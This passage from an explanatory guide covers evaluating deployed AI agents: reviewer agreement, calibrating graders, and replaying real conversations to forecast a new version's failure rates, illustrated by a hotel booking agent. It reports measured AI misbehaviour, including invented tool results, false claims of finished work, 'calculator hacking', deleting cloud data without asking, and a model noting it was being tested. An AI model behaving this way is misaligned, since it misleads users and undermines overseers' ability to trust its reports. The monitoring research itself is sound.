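Published figures can also overstate how well reviewers agree. Three annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) marked the critical error in 110 failed coding runs, but the published kappa of 0.67 covers only the 86 runs on which at least two chose the same step. Kappa was 0.91 on customer-service runs from τ²-bench, but agreement on the category of error was only fair.

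Discussing the definitions helps reviewers agree on labels. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), two annotators labeled cases, discussed the definitions and labeled again. Before the discussion, they agreed on 71.4% of the 21 cases in one dataset. Afterwards, they agreed on 88.2% for one kind of label and 83.3% for the other. Teams that try this should use new transcripts for the second round, because otherwise they may be measuring how well people remember the discussion.

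### Why the criteria shift

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine practitioners grade a model's outputs with a tool that turned their grades into automatic checks. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their criteria, which the researchers call criteria drift. Some wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, but they couldn't do so in the tool without starting over. Others reinterpreted existing criteria. Two first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most of the items were proper nouns. One of them twice gave an output a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

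The sessions were short, but Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and a new model or prompt produces new outputs.

Suppose the hotel's reviewers decide in August that "You should be able to get your money back" counts as a promise, and that this adds 60 cases a week. Prevalence rises from 0.20% to 0.26% although the agent hasn't changed. The team can make the months comparable by relabeling a sample of July's transcripts under the new definition. Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, describes software that checks earlier records whenever a reviewer adds a new pattern. The *AgentRx* annotators developed categories as they read, then froze the definitions and recoded the earlier transcripts. Comparing releases also requires a frozen definition, so the hotel could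 allow changes only between releases.

### NVIDIA's assistant

In three months, employees gave NVIDIA's internal assistant 729 positive ratings and the 495 negative ones described earlier. Shukla and colleagues traced 26 of the negative ratings to errors in routing, which chooses among seven specialized components, and about 16 to faulty rewording.

A grader helped find the routing errors. It marked 140 routings as wrong, and 32 of them were, a precision of 23%. Shukla and colleagues, however, report that it detected routing errors at a rate of 77%. For the rewording errors, people read 250 of the 495 cases and found 10. At that rate, the full set would contain about 20, slightly more than the paper's estimate.

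NVIDIA fixed both problems by training smaller models:

- **Routing:** the team combined the 32 corrections with the positively rated examples and removed duplicates, which left 685. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 60% of them, routed 96% of the rest correctly. The old 70-billion-parameter model also scored 96%, so the measured gain was in speed, from 0.26 to 0.08 seconds.
- **Rewording:** the team chose four of the ten errors as patterns, and a large model generated 5,000 artificial examples from them. Accuracy rose from 73.8% to 77.5%. But the test examples, about 500, came from the same artificial set, and chance could account for much of a difference that small.

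Neither result shows that employees saw fewer failures. The two fixes also addressed less than a tenth of the negative ratings. Shukla and colleagues suspect that much of the rest comes from the stages that retrieve documents and write the answer.

### Airbnb's labels from support staff

At Airbnb, the people who answered customers also did the labeling. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, where "agent" means a human support worker, describe a system that shows staff two suggested replies to each customer. Staff then record four things:

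1. which reply they prefer, and how strongly;
2. whether they used it, and why;
3. whether each document behind the reply was relevant;
4. what information was missing.

Forty people labeled more than 5,000 cases, about 11 a day each, alongside their normal work. A reviewer and a language model then checked whether the labels fitted what the labeler had sent to the customer. Consistency for document relevance was 0.923, compared with 0.436 under the old process of labeling logs afterwards.

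Airbnb retrained the models that find documents, rank them and write replies:

| Measure | Before | Trained on old-style labels | Trained on live labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents found in the top 75 | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Share of the top 8 documents that are relevant | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
| Helpfulness score | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap with the documents people cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
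| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Staff also adopted 4.5% more of the suggestions, and the time to update the models fell from three months to weeks. Old-style labels alone produced between 40% and 70% of each gain in the table, so the benefit of live labeling is only the difference between the last two columns. The test cases came from the live system, which may favor the models trained on it.

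Airbnb compared labeling during a case with labeling after it. The timing mattered only for labels of missing information, which were 76.5% consistent during the case and 63.9% afterwards, apparently because people forget what they had to look up. The hotel could do the same with little extra work by asking staff who take over a conversation to note immediately what the agent didn't know.

NVIDIA and Airbnb both used their labels to update models and retrieval, but neither turned labeled failures into simulated conversations for testing the next version. NVIDIA keeps a regression set of about 300 questions with reference answers, and Airbnb mentions simulation as a way to prepare data in the future.

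### Calibrating a grader and correcting its count

Once people can apply a definition consistently, a grader can apply it to far more transcripts. Calibrating the grader means comparing its labels with human labels. DoorDash uses software that proposes changes to the grader's prompt and keeps those that improve agreement with human labels on held-out sessions. Because the software uses those sessions to choose the prompt, a team needs other labeled transcripts to measure the final grader's recall and false-positive rate.

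A grader's raw count is usually wrong even after calibration. With recall $r$, a false-positive rate $f$ among good conversations and a true failure rate $p$, the flagged rate is $a = rp + f(1-p)$. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{a - f}{r - f}, \qquad \text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{recall} - \text{false-positive rate}}.$$

The formula comes from a 1978 paper on medical screening by Rogan and Gladen, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model graders. The hotel's first detector flagged 2.156% of conversations, with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2.0%:

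$$p = \frac{2.156\% - 2.0\%}{80\% - 2.0\%} = 0.2\%.$$

This answer is right, but it depends on knowing the false-positive rate almost exactly. The same flags imply a failure rate of about 0.33% if the false-positive rate is 1.9%, and no failures at all if it is 2.156%. Recall matters much less. If it were 70% instead of 80%, the estimate would be 0.23%.

Lee and colleagues also derive the estimate's uncertainty. For $n$ graded conversations, and a calibration set with $m_0$ good conversations and $m_1$ failures, the variance is approximately

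$$\frac{\dfrac{a(1-a)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\dfrac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + p^2\,\dfrac{r(1-r)}{m_1}}{(r-f)^2}.$$

If the hotel grades all 100,000 conversations and calibrates on 1,000 good ones and 100 failures, the standard error is 0.57 percentage points, almost three times the 0.2% rate being estimated. The middle term accounts for 99% of the variance. People would have to label about 75,000 good conversations to know the false-positive rate to within a tenth of a percentage point. In an example from Lee and colleagues, where the grader approves 30% of answers, about 200 labels produce an interval less than ten percentage points wide. That may be precise enough for a common outcome, but it is useless for one that occurs in 0.2% of conversations.

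When failures are rarer than the grader's false alarms, people should check the flags. If reviewers read a random 500 of the 2,156 flags and confirm 37 failures, the full set contains about 160, with a 95% interval of roughly 115 to 205. This estimate doesn't depend on the false-positive rate. Dividing 160 by the 80% recall gives 200 failures, or 0.2% of conversations. The recall figure is uncertain, but the hotel can report without it that its detector catches failures in an estimated 0.16% of conversations.

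The correction can fail in other ways:

- **No flags.** In one batch of 100 conversations, the coffee brand's release check flagged nothing, while people confirmed 23 defects. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the formula then gives zero or less whatever the true rate is.
- **Fewer flags than expected false alarms.** *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets the estimate to zero when the flagged rate falls below the grader's 3.2% false-positive rate. Such a zero means only that the grader can't separate the true rate from its own errors.
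- **One calibration for two versions.** *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this can bias a comparison. If the candidate writes longer replies and the grader wrongly flags 2.1% of them instead of 2.0%, the candidate will seem to fail in 0.33% of conversations when its true rate is still 0.2%. The hotel should calibrate on transcripts from each version.

### Ranking what to fix

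DoorDash groups failures by the criterion they violated and ranks the groups by frequency, so that engineers don't choose what to work on based on the most recent or surprising example. The frequencies must describe production traffic, because flagged transcripts mostly reflect what the detector looks for. If 2% of the hotel's guests receive false information about breakfast and the detector doesn't check for it, 500 flagged transcripts will contain about ten such errors and 37 forbidden promises, even though the breakfast error is ten times as common in the week's traffic.

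Severity can reverse the order again. With invented costs:

| Failure | Cases a week | Cost of each | Cost a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| False information about breakfast | 2,000 | €4 | €8,000 |
| Forbidden promise | 200 | €120 | €24,000 |
| Another guest's card number revealed | 0.05 | €100,000 | €5,000 |

The forbidden promise ranks first by weekly cost, and the card number ranks last. Few companies would accept that ranking, because the €100,000 is a guess and an average doesn't reflect the legal trouble a single leak could bring. A sensible rule is to put certain categories, such as leaked payment data, at the top regardless of frequency and rank the rest by cost.

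Severity is also hard to judge consistently. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, agreement between people on damage severity was 0.71, and the grader's accuracy was 0.64, its lowest for any label. Where possible, the hotel should rate severity using facts from its own records, such as the sum promised, instead of asking reviewers to choose between "moderate" and "serious".

Not every category needs a fix right away. Langfuse, which makes monitoring software, suggests choosing for each one whether to fix it, build an evaluator to measure it, or just watch it. The recorded causes can change that choice. If the ambiguous date format caused 60 of the forbidden promises and also 300 wrong check-in reminders, changing the format may deserve priority over a larger category that has no single cause.

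## Replaying real conversations with a new version

Once reviewers have confirmed and sorted the incumbent's failures, the hotel company will want to know how a candidate handles the same situations. The most direct way to find out is replay, in which the team gives the candidate a prefix (the part of a real conversation up to and including one of the guest's messages) and has it write the next reply. In the refund dispute, the candidate would receive everything through the guest's request of 10 June and answer it in the incumbent's place.

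Developers can replay a few chosen prefixes to test the candidate on those cases, or replay a large random sample to also forecast how often it will fail after release. OpenAI calls the second use deployment simulation, and Williams and colleagues have compared its forecasts with how ChatGPT's models later behaved.

### OpenAI's five steps

The procedure runs as follows:

1. The team draws user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and drops the rest.
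2. The candidate writes the next reply in an environment built to resemble production.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has defined yet.
4. The team adds any important new kind to its list of failure categories, freezes the grader's instructions for each category, and counts the failures. The share of replies that the grader marks is the forecast.
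5. After release, the team runs the same graders on the new model's real replies and compares the two rates.

Freezing the graders keeps the predicted and measured failure rates comparable but doesn't make the graders accurate. If a grader misses a third of all failures both before and after release, the two rates can match while both are too low.

Williams and colleagues used 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments, with roughly 200,000 each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 failure categories. Eleven concern harmful content or harmful treatment of the user, such as harassment or unsafe advice about self-harm. Most of the other nine concern dishonest or evasive conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect but fixed those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

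Six of the 20 categories show how varied the GPT-5.4 results were. The figures are failures per 100,000 replies:

| Failure category | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Claiming that unfinished work is complete | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
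| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The top row is probably the most relevant to customer service, since it would include a hotel agent that reports a cancellation it never made. Replay correctly predicted a threefold rise in this category. It also predicted that fabricated facts and calculator hacking would become less common, but both became more common.

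Across all 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the forecast is 10 failures, the actual number might typically be 15 or about 7. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some categories are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate well. On the published GPT-5.4 rates, the correlation works out at about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates.

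### Predicting whether failures will rise or fall

For a release decision, the direction of a change may matter more than the exact rate. Williams and colleagues compared replay's predictions of direction with those from Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test set of production prompts kept because they had caused earlier models to misbehave. If a new model fails on more of these prompts than the old one did, the predicted direction is a rise in the rate.

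The comparison covers nine categories of disallowed content over three releases, or 27 cases. The production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. Replay got the direction of the change right in 12 of those 13, and Challenging Prompts got it right in 7. Both missed a rise in sexual content with GPT-5.2.

Replay was right and Challenging Prompts wrong in five cases, and the reverse never happened. But three of those five cases concern extremist content, where both methods had little evidence. No model failed on any of the extremism prompts, so Challenging Prompts could only predict no change. At about 200,000 conversations per replay, replay's published extremism rates correspond to between one and three failures, and each correct prediction probably depended on a difference of one failure. Without the extremism cases, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts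 in 7, a much smaller lead than the headline figures suggest.

Only four of the 13 cases come from the GPT-5.4 study, and replay got all four right. For the 14 smaller changes, replay was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, which is not much better than chance. The team can't tell before release which changes will be large, so it has to treat a small forecast change as weak evidence.

### Flagged conversations as tests and as forecasts

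Prompts known to cause failures are worse at predicting a new version's failures because they cover only situations where some earlier version went wrong.

Suppose the hotel company keeps all 200 of one week's conversations with forbidden promises and replays them with a candidate, which handles 180 correctly, a 90% drop in failures on this set. But the candidate also generally offers customers slightly more, and it makes a forbidden promise in 0.25% of the 99,800 conversations that the incumbent handled well, which adds about 250 new failures. Total failures rise from 200 to about 270, and the flagged set contains none of the conversations that got worse.

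In OpenAI's data, the failure rate on Challenging Prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% for GPT-5 to 4.1% for GPT-5.1. But Williams and colleagues report that such failures fell in production from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies, and replay had predicted the decrease. GPT-5 also failed on 11.7% of Challenging Prompts about hate, about a thousand times its rate of such failures in production.

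A flagged set also favors the new version, because the deployed version would pass some of the cases it failed if it tried them again. The set may also contain cases the grader misjudges. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model's score on the hate prompts fell from 0.943 to 0.868. OpenAI investigated and found that the low score came from translations of hateful text, which don't violate its policies.

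Flagged conversations are still far more efficient regression tests than a random sample. If an engineer accidentally restores the ambiguous date format, replaying the hotel's 200 saved conversations will reveal the mistake the same afternoon.

OpenAI uses one such set for factual errors that ChatGPT users reported, and checks both whether the new model makes any factual error and whether it repeats the one the user flagged. In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors overall than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. A company that measured only repeated errors would have seen a large improvement and might have assumed that it applied to answers in general.

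In *GPT-5.6*, thezvi, a commentator outside OpenAI, welcomed the greater attention to production traffic because it matters little that a model can be provoked into a hateful statement if it rarely makes one in practice. That argument is reasonable for hateful statements, but not for leaking another guest's card number.

### Replay and the assumption that nothing changes

A harder baseline to beat than Challenging Prompts was the forecast that each failure will be exactly as common with the candidate as it was with the incumbent. A company can make this forecast using only the monitoring it already does.

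Williams and colleagues predicted that replay would be more accurate than this no-change forecast, and the GPT-5.4 data did not bear them out. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the outcome. If the forecast rate is $p$ and graders later mark $K$ of $N$ real replies, the score is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\Big[K\ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\Big],$$

and lower is better. For the same relative error, a category with 300 failures per 100,000 replies counts about 100 times as much as one with three. They then took the difference between the two forecasts' scores in each category, averaged the differences, and asked how often an average at least as favorable to replay would come up if the sign of each difference were random.

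Replay scored better than assuming no change in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). A few categories decided the result. Replay's loss on fabricated facts almost exactly canceled its gain on invented tool results, and it also did much worse on calculator hacking. The test doesn't show that replay is better or worse than assuming no change.

In replay's favor, Williams and colleagues point out that it came closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It came closer in 3 of the other 9. Splitting the categories this way favors replay, because the no-change forecast is by definition off by a factor of at least 1.5 in the group of 11 and by less in the other group.

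Still, a company most needs to know about large changes, and a forecast that assumes no change can never predict one. If the hotel's candidate version were going to invent three times as many tool results as the current version, replay would have a fair chance of revealing it before release. It makes sense to start from the current version's rate and revise the estimate only when replay shows a large difference.

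### How the forecasts changed after registration

Researchers preregister a study by filing their predictions and statistical tests before seeing the results, so they can't adjust either to fit. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4, but the forecasts in their main results are not the ones they filed first.

They registered the original forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release they made the replay environment more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts from the improved version. They kept the same categories, hypotheses, tests and measurement window, and say that nobody on the team inspected the outcomes until 21 April. Then, with the outcomes in front of them, they found two mistakes and corrected both:

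- They had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. This made the no-change forecast look much worse than it was.
- They had made an error in turning Challenging Prompts scores into forecast rates. The correction made that baseline stronger.

| Version | Replay against no change | Replay against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | Better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
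| 20 April, after release, outcomes unseen | Better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | Better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| Corrected, outcomes seen | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | Better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The final p-value for the comparison with Challenging Prompts is just under the conventional limit of 0.05. But Williams and colleagues say it should not be called confirmatory, because it depends on a correction they made after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts they made wholly before release gave a p-value of 0.13. In its shorter announcement, OpenAI says it preregistered its GPT-5.4 predictions but does not mention the correction.

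The 0.047 also calls for caution because of how Williams and colleagues converted test scores into production rates. For each category, they fitted a line through the results of three earlier models, which is very few. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, so the line for that category predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 11.4. Nearly all of replay's advantage comes from non-violent wrongdoing, sexual content and extremism. A better conversion might have made the old tests more competitive.

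They deserve credit for disclosing both corrections, which weakened their own case. A reader who saw only the final row couldn't tell how much the conclusion depended on a single mistyped number. A company that makes its own forecasts could easily copy the practice by saving them, with a date, somewhere the release team can't edit.

### Calculator hacking and the replay environment

The 21-fold error in the GPT-5.4 forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic in its browser while acting as if it had run a search. A team relying on the forecast would have expected the rate to fall to less than a sixth of GPT-5.2's, but it roughly tripled.

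To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Write $r(X \to Y)$ for the failure rate when model $X$ answers prefixes from conversations with model $Y$, and $r(X)$ for the rate when $X$ is in production. Then

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The left side is the forecast error. The middle fraction compares two replays by the same model in the same environment, so it isolates the effect of using conversations with an older model. The last fraction compares GPT-5.4's replay of its own traffic with its actual behavior in that traffic, so it isolates the effect of the environment.

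The environment caused the largest errors. Without it, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5, so it must account for at least a factor of eight in the error in the calculator-hacking forecast. The two effects can also partly cancel, so a small overall error doesn't prove that both are small. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from what served ChatGPT's users, and say they have since fixed this. They don't identify which difference suppressed calculator hacking, but a browser tool that behaved differently in the replay would be an obvious candidate.

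The hotel would make this kind of mistake if its replay environment returned booking dates in an unambiguous format. Thousands of replayed conversations would then give a very precise estimate of how the agent behaves with a tool it won't have in deployment.

A company can measure this before the release by replaying the incumbent on the incumbent's own conversations, for which it already knows the true rate. Say the hotel's replay finds forbidden promises in 0.12% of conversations, when production had 0.2%. About two-fifths of the failures don't show up in replay. If the candidate then fails in 0.06% of its replays, it has failed half as often as the incumbent under the same conditions, so the hotel should forecast half of 0.2%, or 0.1%, rather than 0.06%.

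In a small test using the published figures for GPT-5.4 on the nine categories of disallowed content, the adjusted forecasts were off by a typical factor (the geometric mean) of about 1.4, compared with 1.5 for plain replay and 1.6 for assuming no change. Nine categories are too few to be conclusive, but the adjustment takes little work. It can't help when the environment suppresses a failure almost completely, because then both versions score close to zero and their ratio is mostly noise.

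OpenAI has since moved in this direction with GPT-5.6 Sol. It compared a replay of the new model with a replay of GPT-5.5 to cancel out biases that affect both. It also had GPT-5.5 replay its own traffic to measure the environment's error, and published a median error of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. The main forecasts were that disallowed sexual content would rise 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that false claims of finished work would fall about 30%. The replay contained no calculator hacking, but given the GPT-5.4 forecast, this is only mildly reassuring until production data confirm it.

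OpenAI called a change significant at a p-value below 0.1, without correcting for the number of categories. With 20 categories, about two would pass that test by chance.

The same system card shows a gap in the fifth step. OpenAI could no longer fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with the outcomes because it had changed its replay software so much since GPT-5.5. It said it would prioritize such checks in future. The GPT-5.4 study therefore remains the best test of the method's forecasts for ChatGPT, but it tested an older version of the software.

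A looser check comes from the coding work of OpenAI's own staff. Replays of that work suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions a user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When OpenAI monitored the model's real internal use, it saw increases of similar size, though it doesn't give the forecast and the outcome side by side. For the later model Astra, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the counts behind the halving of serious flags in simulated Codex tasks, which were 34 for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, but Astra's reasoning also mentioned being tested more often, which makes the gap harder to interpret. The card warns against reading the internal results as a measure of safety for outside users.

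### One reply, with no user to react

A replay ends after the candidate's reply, so the team can miss failures that would appear later in the conversation. If the hotel's candidate answers a cancellation request with "Could you confirm your booking number?", the grader will find nothing wrong, even though the candidate might have promised a refund two replies later if someone had answered its question.

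Williams and colleagues say that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures. That is plausible for ChatGPT, where a single answer often contains the whole failure. The finding may not carry over to a booking agent, which works through a case over several exchanges, looks things up between them and changes records as it goes.

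The sample includes later points in each conversation, since the chosen user message need not be the first. But the deployed version wrote the replies before those points, so the new version has to continue from questions it might not have asked and sometimes from promises it would not have made.

### Avoiding an error and recovering from it

In the refund dispute, the point where the prefix ends determines what the replay tests:

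| The prefix ends with | What the candidate faces | What the replay tests |
|---|---|---|
| "I'd like to cancel my stay." | No error so far | Whether it avoids the forbidden promise |
| "Great, when will I get the money?" | The incumbent's promise, in what looks like its own earlier message | Whether it notices the promise and corrects it |

A candidate that reads dates correctly might still answer the second message with "within five days", because it trusts the conversation history it was given. If the team concluded from that answer that the date fault had survived, it would send an engineer to look for a fault the candidate doesn't have.

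Mixing the two kinds of prefix also distorts a forecast. If each of the week's 200 misled guests asks when the money will come, and the incumbent repeats its promise every time, it will have made 400 forbidden promises in 400,000 replies, or 0.1%.

- A candidate that never makes the first promise would have a rate of zero in production. In the replay, though, it meets 200 conversations where the promise already exists. If it goes along with half of them, the forecast is 100 failures, or 0.025%.
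- A worse candidate makes the first promise to 400 guests and always repeats it, so its production rate would be 800 failures, or 0.2%. The replay contains the 400 first promises, but only the 200 follow-up questions that the incumbent's guests asked. The forecast is 600 failures, or 0.15%.

In both cases the forecast falls between the incumbent's rate and the candidate's true rate. Replaying old conversations can therefore understate how much better or worse a candidate is. The GPT-5.4 study suggests the distortion was moderate for ChatGPT, since old prefixes never caused an error of more than about 2.5. The distortion could be larger for an agent whose mistakes lead to long arguments with the customer.

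The hotel can fix this by running the grader on the incumbent's replies in each prefix and separating the prefixes that already contain the failure. It can then report separately how often the candidate avoids the failure and how often it recovers from it. When the hotel turns a confirmed failure into a regression test for the date fault, it should cut the conversation just before the agent's first wrong step, which is one reason reviewers need to mark that step. If the incumbent misread the date before its first reply, the prefix can end with the guest's message, provided the candidate has to look up the booking itself. If the prefix included the incumbent's lookup and mistaken reasoning, the candidate would start with the error already made.

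### Continuing conversations that have gone wrong

Recovery is worth testing in its own right because guests return to old conversations after an upgrade, and the new version then has to deal with whatever replies the old one produced.

Anthropic tests whether its Claude models can change course after a conversation about mental health, suicide or self-harm has drifted in a worrying direction. It takes real conversations that users shared anonymously through its feedback button and has the model continue them, a technique it calls prefilling.

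Like OpenAI's method, Anthropic's keeps a real conversation history fixed and has a new model write what comes next, but it differs in purpose and in how conversations are selected. Anthropic picks conversations by subject from those that users chose to send in, so the test measures how well Claude recovers in these cases, not how often it mishandles such conversations in general. A company would want to know about poor recovery here even if it affected very few people.

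For the hotel, the equivalent is a set of conversations in which the deployed version has already promised money. To pass, the new version must recover well, for example by telling the guest plainly that the earlier message was wrong and offering to pass the case to a person. "Makes no forbidden promise" is too weak a criterion, because the new version could meet it by changing the subject.

### Replay with public conversations

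Outside auditors can't normally replay private conversations, and a new company has none to replay. Both could use public ones, such as WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish the de-identified transcripts.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the failure rates with those in production. The replay rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent conversations. The WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a given category 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but would still leave an auditor wrong in more than a third of comparisons.

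Individual forecasts also vary widely in accuracy. In a companion analysis that added two older models, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. If an auditor's replay gave 20 failures per 100,000 replies, the real figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 220. An auditor could use such a forecast to tell common failures from very rare ones, but not to check a company's claim that it has halved the rate of a particular failure.

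The old prompts did bring out at least one new failure. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at a rate similar to its rate in production, although people had written those messages more than a year before the model existed. So a prefix only has to create an opportunity for the failure, even if the failure never occurred in the original conversation.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare models from different companies, which is rarely possible with private data. They replayed 10,000 prompts with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to provoke serious misconduct. The WildChat and Petri rankings of these models were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

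Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement and don't know which is right. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that also governs behavior in high-stakes situations, or Petri's overall scores may depend largely on common faults, such as poor handling of uncertainty. In the second case, the agreement is weak evidence about rare and serious misconduct. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so that check can't rule out a shared preference. A judge from another developer would have been more informative.

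The results are least encouraging for companies with agents that use tools. About two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. For six categories closely tied to agents' work, including invented tool results and false claims of finished work, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. A hotel choosing between two models could use WildChat to compare how they handle harassment or medical questions, but it would need prefixes that contain bookings to find out which model is more likely to misread a booking and promise a refund.

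## Building simulated users and tools from past conversations

A replay ends after one reply, so it doesn't show what the candidate would do if the guest objected. The hotel team can't fix this by sending the candidate the rest of the guest's recorded messages one at a time, because those messages stop making sense once the candidate says something the incumbent didn't.

In the refund dispute, the incumbent promised a refund and the guest answered, "Great, when will I get the money?" If the candidate instead correctly tells her that no refund is due, her next recorded message will still be about a refund that the candidate never promised. Whether the candidate corrects her or goes along with her, its response won't show how it treats a guest who has just been told "no". *Build, Judge, Optimize* (Herrera, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with a grocery-shopping assistant at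 DoorDash, where even changing a prompt made the later user messages in a log unusable.

A simulated user avoids the problem because it is a language model that can react to the candidate. It receives a description of the guest, reads each of the candidate's replies and writes the guest's next message. Since the conversation can now differ from the transcript, the team has to write a test situation, called a scenario, that specifies what the transcript used to supply: what the guest wants and knows, what the booking system contains, and what counts as a correct ending.

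### From a reviewed transcript to a scenario

The hotel team starts from the confirmed failure and uses the invented case with the 1 May cut-off, which keeps the ambiguous date but leaves out the real guest's details. The invented guest booked on 2 May and asks on 6 August to cancel a stay that begins on 8 August. She has missed the seven-day deadline for later bookers, so she isn't owed anything.

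Published test sets divide a scenario into similar parts. The template in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) asks for the user's goal, the initial state, hidden facts about the user, a persona, the expected tool calls and the success criteria, and it forbids real customer data. For the hotel, the parts might be:

| Part | In the refund scenario | Who receives it |
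|---|---|---|
| Goal | Cancel the stay and get back the €480 she paid | Simulated guest |
| Knowledge | Her booking number, arrival date and price | Simulated guest |
| What she keeps back | The booking date; if asked, she says "some time in spring" | Simulated guest |
| Manner | Short lower-case messages without a greeting | Simulated guest |
| Choices | After a refusal she asks once for an exception, then keeps the booking | Simulated guest |
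| Current date | 6 August 2026 | Simulated guest and candidate |
| Policy in force | The terms with the 1 May cut-off | Candidate |
| Booking record | Booked "02/05/2026", arriving "08/08/2026", €480 paid | Simulated tools |
| Tool answers | The lookup returns the record, and the other tools record any cancellation or refund that the candidate orders | Simulated tools |
| Pass criterion | The candidate promises no money, explains the terms before she decides, and leaves the booking active with no refund recorded | Grader |

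The arrival date is 8 August because "08/08/2026" means the same day whichever number is the month. If the guest arrived on 20 August, the tool would return "20/08/2026", and the candidate could work out that the day comes first, which would make the scenario easier than it looks.

The guest withholds the booking date for a similar reason. If she wrote "I booked on 2 May", the candidate wouldn't have to read the ambiguous date. But Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *RealUserSim* that one model they used as a simulated customer, Claude 3 Sonnet, volunteered information that its instructions told it to hold back.

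The simulated guest also shouldn't receive the cancellation terms or the pass criterion, since a real guest may not know the terms and can't know how the hotel grades its agent. It is easy to give a simulated user too much information. Alcobaça and colleagues built a simple simulator to compare with Nubank's main one, and its instructions give the simulated customer the agent's tool definitions and product requirements, which few real bank customers have read.

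The row for her choices keeps runs comparable. Without it, the simulated guest might accept the refusal in one run and cancel anyway in the next, so the correct final state of the booking would differ. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for voice agents, attaches a decision tree to each user's goal to settle the simulated caller's choices in advance.

A pass criterion should require particular steps only where the policy does. *VAmoS Bench* (2026) includes a scenario where a caller has lost an active card, wants a replacement, and presses the agent to skip the required freeze. An agent that ordered the replacement before freezing the card could reach the same final state, but the old card would have stayed usable in the meantime, so the agent passes only if it follows the policy's order. At the hotel, the candidate can look up the booking before or after it reads the terms, so the criterion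 shouldn't specify an order.

### Writing the guest's manner

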